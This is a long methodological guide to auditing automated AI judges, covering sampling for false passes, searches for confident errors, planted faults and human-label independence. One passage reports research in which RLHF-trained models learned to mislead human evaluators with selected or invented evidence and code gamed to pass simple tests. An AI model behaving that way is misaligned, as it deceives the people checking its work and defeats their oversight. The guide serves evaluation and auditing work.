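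An auditor should read extra top-rated answers if the protocol sets a separate limit for them. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes at least 299 answers from that stratum, regardless of how many are read from the others. Extra reading also makes sense if top-rated answers go straight to users while someone checks the rest, or if the top-rated stratum is small. If that stratum held only 800 of the 16,000 passes, a proportional sample of 400 would include 20 of them. With the right weights, the extra reading doesn't bias the estimate of the overall share of wrong answers, but it can make the estimate less precise, as the table's last row shows.

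*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, proposes seven methods for choosing which answers people label, and reports up to a 41% relative improvement in precision over random sampling. The methods are designed to estimate agreement between AI judges and people rather than the false-pass share. An auditor could use one to estimate the false-pass share if it gave every passed answer a known, nonzero chance of selection.

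### Repeated questions, duplicates and missing answers

A log often contains many answers to the same question, and if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. This doesn't harm the estimate for that log if the auditor draws individual answers at random from the whole log. It becomes a problem if the auditor draws questions instead and has people read every answer to each, which is tempting because the readers then have fewer questions to research.

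If people read m answers to each question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question, then n answers are worth only

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose people read 10 answers to each of 40 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5. The 400 answers provide as much information as about 73 independent ones. For a false-pass share of 8.75%, the margin of error increases from 2.8 percentage points to 6.5.

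Repeated questions also matter when the auditor wants to predict how the judge will do on new questions, even if the sample was completely random. A log with thousands of answers to 50 questions is good evidence about those questions but weak evidence about others. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 2,225 requests grouped into 68 long data-analysis tasks. The requests in a task build on each other, so one early mistake can spoil many later answers. To calculate margins of error for different types of request, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew whole tasks at random and recomputed the results. An auditor can calculate margins of error the same way by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its sampled answers.

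When a sample contains exact duplicates, auditors must decide whether to count every copy or only distinct replies. Suppose 800 of the 1,400 false passes are copies of one wrong reply that a chatbot sent to 800 customers. The false-pass share is 8.75% of the replies that customers received, but only about 4% of the distinct replies. Estimates of harm should use the higher figure. People need to label the reply only once, but the calculation should count it every time it appears in the sample.

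Sometimes people can't label an answer because the file is damaged or a source has disappeared. Replacing it with another answer could bias the result if answers that can't be labeled are more likely to be wrong. The auditor should keep it in the sample and calculate the result twice, counting all such answers first as right and then as wrong. Under a rule that allows at most 4 wrong answers in 200, an auditor who finds 3 wrong answers and 2 that can't be labeled can't approve the judge, because all 5 could be wrong.

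### What an overall agreement rate can conceal

Published audits of judges often sample by verdict or type of question and then report a single agreement rate. Xu and colleagues audited DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had judged agents' answers by comparing them with a reference. People labelled 225 answers it had passed and 225 it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. Their labels agreed with 93.1% of the verdicts, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the judge was reliable.

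But people marked 22 of the 225 passed answers wrong, or 9.8%. (The counts in the paper's table add up to 229 passes, which would make it 9.6%.) They marked only 9 of the failed answers right. The error rate among passes was therefore nearly 10%, higher than the roughly 7% suggested by the agreement rate. People also used the same instructions as the judge, so they could not have caught errors caused by those instructions.

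The 9.8% is unweighted, so the rate for the whole benchmark could differ. The sample had 75 answers from each of six subject areas, and the areas vary greatly in size. Sports makes up a sixth of the sample but only 3 of the 68 tasks. With the number of passes and false passes in each area, an auditor could weight the areas as in the example above. The sample was also balanced across the five models, so the weights would have to account for the models.

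Agreement can also vary widely between strata. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. It included several versions of each request, from openly dishonest to carefully disguised, plus a harmless one. GPT-5.5 judged whether the replies were refusals, and three people labelled 200 replies to each version.

| Version of the request | GPT-5.5 agrees with the human majority | All three people agree |
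|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The overall agreement of 90.8% describes none of these versions well. It also depends on the mix of versions, which was equal in the benchmark. If 60% of real requests resembled the covert version and the rest were harmless, the same judge would agree with people about 86% of the time.

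The weakest stratum would have been hard to guess, since agreement was high for the most heavily disguised requests. The way Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote the requests probably explains this. The overt and most covert versions ask for a specific piece of work, such as a table or a paragraph, and it is usually clear whether the model supplied it. The other two dishonest versions often ask for advice, which a model can give in part. People also disagreed most on those versions, so some of the judge's apparent errors there may be debatable.

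An auditor can't convert these figures into false-pass shares without also counting how many of each version's replies help the user cheat but are labeled refusals by the judge.

### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers in the United States have used a similar method for years. Parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and often use software to find them among millions of files. The software ranks the files, people review those at the top, and the rest go unread. In a check called an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the unread files to look for relevant documents that were missed.

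The test can be misleading if reviewers missed relevant documents outside the pile being sampled. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4 million remain unread. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so the review seems to have found 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two piles show that reviewers wrongly rejected about 300,000 relevant documents, and that only 225,000 of those they accepted are relevant, so the review actually found 225,000 out of about 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a document-review company and has advised plaintiffs, who usually benefit from stricter checks.

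A real case from June 2026 had a similar gap. According to the ACEDS article, the law firm Redgrave reported that one review had found 100% of relevant documents, based on a sample of the unread pile. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, the figure was 64%. Human reviewers had rejected relevant documents, so those documents never reached the unread pile. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, warn that parties often use the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop and check the result.

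Several courts now require samples from all three piles. Auditors of automated judges may also need more than one sample when other steps affect which answers reach users. For example, if employees can approve answers that the judge failed, a sample of the judge's passes will give the right false-pass share for the judge but will not include the answers employees approved. The auditor will need a separate sample of those approvals to find out how many wrong answers users receive.

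## Searching for the errors a random sample would miss

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many passed answers are wrong, but it can miss a rare kind of error. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 top-rated answers in the log recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. A random sample of 200 top-rated answers has only an 18% chance of including any of those 12, even though they may be the most harmful answers in the log.

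Auditors therefore also run a targeted search, reading answers they have some reason to think are wrong. This can show that a kind of error exists and what it looks like, but not how common errors are. If people find 30 wrong answers among 100 suspicious ones, the false-pass share of the whole log could still be 1% or 20%. The exception is a search that draws answers at random and records each answer's chance of being drawn, such as 1 in 10 for answers that mention a drug and 1 in 100 for the rest. The auditor can then weight the results as in any random sample.

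### Paying people to find confident errors

Research on these searches began with classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a few categories and usually give a confidence score. Researchers call a classifier's confident errors "unknown unknowns" because its output shows no sign of a problem.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied a classifier that detected hate speech on web pages so that advertisers could avoid those pages. Hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of pages. If a classifier detects 95% of hateful pages, people would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it had passed as harmless.

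The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. It took them several attempts to get the incentives right:

1. At first, workers earned a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. They had to wait minutes or hours while other people checked the pages, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing.
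2. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. Many workers submitted harmless pages that it had called hateful, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had passed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.
3. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid more when the classifier had been more confident.

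For comparison, students checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. They found that the hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages and a second classifier, which detected adult content, was wrong on 16%. Among the pages workers submitted, the error rates were 27% and 25%. This comparison overstates the workers' advantage because they could see the classifier's verdict before deciding what to submit, so the percentages leave out pages they tried and dropped.

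The search and the sample uncovered largely different errors. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the students' sample were close calls. Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new classifier on each set of errors. The one trained on the workers' finds did well on other finds by workers, which suggests that these errors followed patterns. But each classifier did badly on the other set.

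An auditor could use the same scheme on an automated judge by paying outsiders for wrong answers that it passes, and paying most for those it gives full marks. Someone else would have to confirm each error before payment. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives readable rules that approximate how a classifier makes its confident predictions, then challenges workers to find exceptions to them. With or without such rules, workers will miss errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise.

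### Searching group by group

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had an algorithm choose what people check. In one of their tests, a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and only cats of other colours. It then confidently labelled many pale dogs as cats. Their method looks for clusters of errors like this one:

1. Collect the items that the classifier puts in the category of interest, such as "cat", with more than 65% confidence.
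2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description.
3. Have a person check one item from each group.
4. Give every group a score, check a random item from the group with the highest score, update the scores and repeat.

The last step is what mathematicians call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Leaving out some refinements, a group's score is

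score = share of checked items that were errors + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of items checked in that group and N is the number checked in all groups. Suppose people have checked 100 items. A group with 8 errors in 20 scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. A group with no errors in 4 scores 0 + 1.52, so the algorithm tries that group next. If more checks there find nothing, its score soon drops. The full method also gives less weight to old results as people use up a group's items, and it can deduct a cost for items that take longer to read.

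Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, objective and subjective sentences, Amazon reviews, and the cats and dogs, checking 20% of the eligible items in each. It found errors more efficiently than selecting items at random, checking the least confident predictions, or choosing items unlike the training data. Among the animals, the algorithm repeatedly selected from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but rarely selected white cats. The method depends on errors occurring in clusters that the available features can distinguish. The researchers acknowledge that it can otherwise do no better than a blind search.

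A method that goes where errors are plentiful can keep finding the same one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran an ideal version of the bandit search on pictures of cats and dogs, and its first five finds were nearly alike, mostly tabby cats near a cage. They proposed valuing a set of errors by how much of the data it helps to explain:

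value = sum over all items of (confidence in the item × its similarity to the nearest error found)

A second tabby by a cage adds almost nothing to this sum, while a new kind of error adds a lot. Bansal and Weld's search checks whichever item has the largest expected contribution. It scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on this measure across the four datasets, and achieved about 61% of what a similar search could have achieved if given the locations of all the errors. The bandit's designers didn't build it to maximise this measure, so the size of the gap is unsurprising.

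### Errors beyond what confidence predicts

A classifier that is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions should get about 20 of them wrong. A search that finds 20 errors there has learned nothing except that the stated confidence was accurate. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, therefore measured searches by the ratio

discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the items checked

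If people find 40 errors in those 100 predictions, the ratio is 2.

Maurer and Bennette also repeated Bansal and Weld's experiment on 1,000 random subsets of each dataset. On all four datasets, checking the least confident predictions above the 65% threshold scored higher on Bansal and Weld's measure than their method did. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite, so which method does better seems to depend on how researchers set up the test.

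Maurer and Bennette's own search gives more credit for more confident errors and for errors that are spread out. On the cats-and-dogs dataset, its median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's method and 1.6 times that of either the bandit search or the least-confident search. On two of the text datasets, all four searches did about equally well.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran a stricter test on three sets of images. They first adjusted the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy on a separate set of images. On two of the three sets, the bandit, the least-confident search, random selection and Bansal and Weld's method all had ratios near 1, so by this measure the searches did no better than random selection.

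Their new method, which did better, measures how much a program must alter an image's pixels before the classifier labels it differently. It then selects for checking first the images that need unusually little alteration given the classifier's confidence. After 20 checks on the cat and dog images, it had found four times as many errors as expected from the classifier's stated confidence. After 50 checks, the ratio was falling but still above 2.

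Researchers tested all these searches on classifiers and deliberately created most of the blind spots, for example by removing every black cat from the training images. The errors of language-model judges may not form such neat clusters. An auditor can calculate a discovery ratio only if someone recorded a probability, because a score of 5 out of 5 is not a probability. Text also has no close equivalent to imperceptible changes to pixels. Until researchers test these methods on judges, an auditor who tries one should also check an equal number of randomly chosen answers and compare the errors found.

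### Disagreement with a second judge or a tool

A common way to find wrong answers that a judge has passed is to run a second judge on the passed answers and have people read the ones it rejects. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 top-rated answers are wrong. If the second judge rejects half of the wrong answers and 10% of the 11,400 right ones, it rejects 300 wrong answers and 1,140 right ones. People who read those 1,440 answers will find that 21% are wrong, about four times the 5% they would find in a random sample.

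But a second judge won't catch the mistakes it shares with the first. If it repeats 95% of the first judge's mistakes, as other models did with Jev's most confident errors, it will reject only 30 of the wrong answers. Those 30 would make up just 2.6% of its 1,170 rejections, so the auditor would find more errors by reading the same number of answers at random.

Using many judges helps if the auditor lets a minority of them reject an answer. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of Jain and colleagues' work, reports that letting any 4 of the 14 judges reject a piece of feedback cut the maximum error to 2.8% and handled missing data, which a majority vote did not. The rule still missed most of the invalid feedback.

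A program that looks up every citation, repeats every calculation or runs the code is less likely to share a judge's misconceptions, because it checks something different. Each check is narrow, though. A citation checker will catch an invented article but miss a real one that says the opposite of what the answer claims.

### Edited and planted answers

Auditors can also create wrong answers and see whether the judge passes them. For example, they can slightly change the meaning of a right answer, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. All seven of their judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that stated it more firmly, by an average of 12 percentage points.

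An auditor can use a result like this to decide which answers in the log to read. If a judge overlooks missing hedges, the auditor can read passed answers that make firm claims from weak evidence. Such answers may be common in systems whose prompts require accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that these prompts lead a model to claim less but sound more certain, because hedges and conditions look like inaccuracy.

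Auditors can plant whole failures to imitate answers that take the wrong approach from the start, which small edits can't do. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), researchers inserted faults such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into records of AI coding sessions. They had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 records from 1 to 10. Some models were consistently harsher than others, so a pass mark that suits one judge may be too lenient for another.

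Auditors know which answers they spoiled, so they can use planted errors to measure how often the judge misses each kind of error. These miss rates apply only to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Planting also can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools, and its systems handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. It uses automated judges to look for failures afterwards, with a separate judge for each kind of failure, such as factual errors, excessive praise or mishandling a student in crisis. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe how they made 21 of these judges less strict without missing the worst failures.

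The judges had been raising too many false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 fail verdicts from a six-month period and disagreed with 94% of them. This disagreement sampling covered only answers that the judges had failed, so it could not find any that they had wrongly passed.

The team rewrote most of the judge prompts so that only clear failures counted, and chose the best model for each judge. It also had most judges grade each answer up to three, four or five times, and fail it only if every run agreed. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of fail verdicts dropped from 4,002 to 88, and the share of them that people confirmed as real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%.

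To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the team planted 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The new versions caught all of them, including some that the old versions had missed. The old versions missed more than a quarter of the planted mathematical errors, so the planted cases exposed real weaknesses. The team also used these cases to reject a prompt that passed a reply in which the AI ignored a student's distress and answered only the academic question.

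The perfect score is weaker evidence about failures in general. Rohlfs and colleagues kept only cases that people considered unambiguous, and they say they dropped cases on which people and AI judges disagreed. That removes the failures AI judges are worst at recognising, although the researchers say they did not filter cases this way for two of the judges, including the one for student safety. They also used the same 570 cases to choose the final versions of the judges. For the four most critical judges, a version was eligible only if it caught every planted case.

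Some judges were also tested on small samples. Even if the cases had been a random sample of severe failures, a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter of such failures. A judge that caught 79 out of 79 could still miss about 5%.

Requiring several runs to agree before failing an answer also reduces detection of subtle failures more than obvious ones. If runs are independent and a judge recognises an obvious failure 99% of the time, all five runs will fail the answer 95% of the time. For a subtler failure that it recognises 80% of the time, all five will fail the answer only 33% of the time. Testing on a set of egregious cases would barely reveal this drop in detection. The team stores split verdicts for lower-priority review, but the process stops at the first pass, so an answer that passes on the first run has no split verdict to review.

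Rohlfs and colleagues do not report reading real messages that the judges had passed, which would be the most direct check. People reviewed the answers that the judges had failed, and both sets of test cases were artificial. The team had earlier included random samples of real messages in its tests but dropped them because true failures were too rare to affect the results. The team relies on user feedback to reveal new kinds of failure.

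The team had good reasons not to draw a random sample. Analysts have little time, these judges don't decide what students see, and other safeguards operate while students use the tools. A random sample of 299 messages with no failures would rule out a failure rate above 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million messages. Still, a random sample would have offered some protection against common failures that nobody had thought to plant. Without one, the study gives no estimate of the false-pass share.

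### Complaints from users

Users sometimes notice errors that auditors would never have imagined. Attenberg and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the error becomes visible to users. A bank learns about most credit-card fraud because customers see the charges, but an advertiser may never find out that its ad appeared beside a hateful page.

People are more likely to complain about AI errors that have quick and visible effects, such as code that crashes, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that a judge is reliable. When a complaint is justified, the auditor should check whether the judge passed the answer and then read other passed answers to similar questions, since most people who received those answers won't have complained.

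### Letting a program choose the next answer

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) audits judges that pick the better of two answers, choosing which verdicts to review as human labels come in. It starts with a few labels and trains a small network to estimate how likely people are to agree with each verdict. It applies what the network has learned to similar comparisons, then selects cases for people to label that are uncertain, influential or unlike those already labelled. After several rounds, it reverses the verdicts it predicts people would reject.

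On coding questions, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched human preferences 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels. For a small Qwen model, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, though results varied by almost 10 percentage points between runs. Standard methods did worse even with about six times as many labels, reaching at most 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Qwen.

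Little of this improvement seems to come from choosing the right cases for people to read. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AURA raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%, but agreement still reached 66.4% with randomly chosen cases. Spreading the labels to similar cases mattered far more, as agreement fell to about 53% without that step.

AURA always picks the cases with the highest priority, so there are no selection probabilities from which to estimate an error rate. It is also likely to miss a false pass that it wrongly rates as safe, especially if the answer resembles others that people have approved. The labels record which answer people preferred, so AURA can't detect an error if people preferred the answer containing it. AURA also uses these labels to correct the verdicts, so an auditor would need new labels to evaluate the corrected judge.

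### Dividing 500 labels

Suppose an auditor can afford 500 labels for the log with 16,000 passed answers, of which 12,000 are top-rated. A reasonable division for a first audit would be:

| Labels | What people read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | A random sample of passes, with 225 top-rated answers and 75 others | It is the only part that gives an error rate, and it can reveal common errors that nobody expected |
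| 60 | Passes rejected by a tool or a second judge | They are cheap to find and often wrong, unless the judges share a blind spot |
| 40 | Edited and planted answers | People must confirm that each one is wrong before it can test the judge |
| 40 | Passes that users complained about, and answers to similar questions | They can reveal errors that neither the auditor nor another model would suspect |
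| 60 | Passes that resemble errors already found | They show whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern |

Using some of the labels for the search makes the random sample's estimate surprisingly little less precise. If the false-pass share is 8.75%, as in the earlier example, 500 random labels give a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, and 300 give 3.1. But cutting the random sample to 100 would widen the margin to 5.4 points, which is too much for most decisions.

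The last 60 labels should stay in reserve until the other results are in. Bansal and Weld's tabby cat example is a good argument for using only a limited number of them, perhaps ten, on any one pattern. Once people understand an error, finding another example of it is less useful than checking a different group.

Other audits will need to divide their labels differently. To show that fewer than 1% of top-rated answers are wrong, people must read a random sample of at least 299 of them, so the auditor would have to move at least 74 labels from the search to the random sample. If a recent audit has already measured the error rate and neither the judge nor the answering system has changed, most of the labels can go to the search.

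The auditor must keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose people find 26 wrong answers in the random sample of 300, and 48 among the 160 real answers from the search. The false-pass share estimated from the random sample is 8.7%. Pooling the results would give 74 out of 460, or 16%, which reflects how well the search worked more than how the judge performed.

A search can still lead to a reliable count of a particular error. If it finds an answer with a dangerous dose of a drug, a program can list every passed answer that mentions the drug, and people could read them all if there were, say, 90. The protocol should specify in advance whether one severe error found this way is enough to reject the judge, because the team will have a reason to argue that a case from outside the random sample doesn't count.

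## Getting human labels that the judge has not influenced

Once the auditor has collected answers from the random sample and the targeted search, human readers have to decide which ones are wrong. The audit treats their labels as the truth, so if the judge influences the labels, the judge will usually look more accurate than it is. The influence is direct when readers see the judge's verdict, and indirect when they ask another AI model for help. A wrong answer can also persuade readers who do neither, for the same reasons the judge passed it.

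### Whom to recruit

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend experts when possible and, at a minimum, highly trained crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). Untrained crowdworkers can cost more than their pay rate suggests. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people and models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Because all 41 were still paid, the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. People recruited locally were right 80.8% of the time, more often than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

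An auditor should test candidate labellers on a few answers whose correctness is already settled, whatever expertise they claim. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers were less reliable than language models at labelling texts. If an auditor hired labellers like these, many of the judge's apparent errors would actually be mistakes by the labellers.

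### What readers may see

Readers need whatever they would need to do the task themselves: the user's request, any documents that came with it, and ordinary reference works. They also need the answer they are checking and the audit's definition of a wrong answer. They should not see the judge's verdict, score or reasons, or other readers' labels. They also should not see the judge prompt, which LongDS-Bench gave its readers as instructions.

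It is best to hide who wrote the answer too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming the source of an argument bias people's judgements of its logic, and that they bias people more than they bias language models. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts relabelled records of AI agents working together. The experts did not know which model had produced a record, how it had scored or what the judge had decided.

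If an audit covers only answers the judge passed, readers who know this also know every verdict. To hide the verdicts, the auditor can mix in some failed answers and tell readers only that the set contains both right and wrong answers. File names, column headings and the order of the answers can also reveal the verdicts.

### How a suggested label changes a human one

Showing people the judge's verdicts and asking them to correct the mistakes may influence their labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar arrangement in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. In the main part, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

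One group worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one as options already highlighted in the form.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's themes, three votes needed | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4's themes, all five votes needed | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the human majority as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

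The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed themes and wrongly added ones. GPT-4's labels did not change, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19.

Marking the suggestions as AI-generated did little to reduce their influence, since the overlap was at least 81% in every format. People who saw suggestions failed the comprehension checks no more often than the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. They also felt more confident, and they agreed with each other more because they all saw the same suggestions. High agreement between readers therefore doesn't show that they worked independently.

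Themes in a conversation are open to interpretation, and some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. Experts checking a calculation may be harder to sway. But the suggestions did not make people faster, so an auditor has little to gain by showing them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people to correct a judge's output leads to "rubber-stamping".

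It is safer to show people the model's output only after they have made their own judgement, as the annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. Comparing the two can be useful, because the model's output sometimes included things that people had missed. An audit should keep an unchanged record of the label each reader gave before the comparison.

### Readers who consult an AI

Readers who never see the judge's verdict may still ask a chatbot for one. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had overlooked it. Nine of the researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Earlier studies cited in the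 paper put crowdworkers' use of AI for writing at 30–40%, and found that 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions.

These figures are for written text, and people may use AI less when they only have to choose a label. But AI use would be harder to detect in labels. The researchers most often recognised it by its writing style, which a choice of "right" or "wrong" doesn't have, or by unusually fast completion.

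Suppose honest readers catch 90% of the wrong answers that a judge passes, but a third of the labels really come from a chatbot that catches only 20%. The overall catch rate falls to 67%, and the auditor cannot tell which labels to distrust.

The usual precautions against AI use are weak. Among researchers who had noticed AI use and taken precautions, about two thirds had warned people against it and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may give people the idea of using AI, and anyone can get around a block on copying by photographing the screen.

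An audit needs so few readers that the auditor can know them by name, pay them by the hour and, for sensitive work, have them read in a supervised room. Each label should include a short reason that cites a passage, a calculation or a test result. The rules must specify that readers may search for documents, use a calculator and run code, but may not ask a model whether the answer is right.

### When the answer itself is persuasive

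*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI-written texts were and found that assertiveness distorted people's error labels. People's overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes. This is a serious problem for an audit that looks for confident wrong answers, because their confident tone can make readers less likely to notice the errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much worse the problem gets when developers train a model to please people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that get high scores from a program trained to imitate human ratings. The researchers had people judge answers from the same model before and after this training. In one task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers,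 and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 engineering and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether code the model had written worked.

After training, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose by 18 points.

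The trained model had learned to defend wrong choices with selected or invented evidence. Its faulty programs often passed the tests that the students wrote. The students tended to write two or three simple tests for each program, while the benchmark had 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had encouraged this in training by rewarding programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, which was their way of imitating human checking.

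The models were small ones from 2023, and the readers had only three minutes per passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to skim or trust the model's argument. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. The experiment shows what hurried readers miss, and careful readers should do better.

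Current models can still be very persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated language models as more persuasive and more reliable than human advisers. A helpful track record made the models more persuasive, but not the human advisers. A reader who has just confirmed twenty correct answers from one system may likewise check the twenty-first less carefully.

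Readers can protect themselves by working in this order:

1. Read the request and the sources, and attempt the task before opening the answer. If it is too long, write down what a right answer would have to contain.
2. Open the answer and compare its conclusion with the attempt.
3. Check the claims that matter. Find the cited passage, repeat the calculation, or run the code on awkward inputs such as an empty file or a very large number.
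4. Choose a label, and record the evidence for it and the time taken.

If the reader's attempt and the answer differ, the reader should check both again, because the mistake may be in the attempt. Nobody can work out a research-level proof in an afternoon, so a specialist has to check the argument line by line instead.

Readers should also be allowed to say they are unsure. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged this by paying the students $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. An auditor should pay the same for every label and pass the uncertain cases to someone with more expertise.

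### METR's review of code that had passed its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study that compared a test-based judge, the test programs in SWE-bench Verified, with expert readers. The readers were four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to code) written by five AI models. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 of the original human patches as controls. The projects had already accepted all 47, so a perfectly consistent reviewer would presumably have accepted them again.

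The maintainers accepted only 68% of the control patches. METR treated this as the most that any author could expect and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, and METR would have blamed the models for 11 points that came from the reviewers' strictness. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

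The adjustment is rough. With only 47 controls, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. To check that, METR would have needed a second set of controls made up of patches known to be faulty.

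A rejected patch may not be a false pass. The maintainers recorded whether a patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or worked but was poorly written, and the 24-point gap combines all three. The tests were meant to check only the first two. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than those of the Anthropic models.

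The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, but METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, because it could not provide the checks that normally run during a review. This may have made them more trusting, in which case the measured gap is smaller than the true one. Some may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

Only one maintainer read each patch, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed. The figures are a poor guide to current models because the AI models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. An auditor who repeats the study should tell the maintainers nothing about the tests, add faulty patches as controls, and ask "does it work?" separately from "would you accept it?"

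### What reader errors do to the estimate

Suppose 5% of the answers a judge passes are wrong. Readers catch 90% of these but also condemn 3% of the right answers. The apparent false-pass share is then

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0735

or 7.35%, almost half as much again as the true figure. About 39% of the answers on the list of errors would in fact be right. The distortion is greatest when the judge is good, because there are so many right answers to condemn:

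| True false-pass share | Wrong answers caught | Right answers condemned | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 2.97% | 3.87% |
| 5% | 4.50% | 2.85% | 7.35% |
| 20% | 18.00% | 2.40% | 20.40% |

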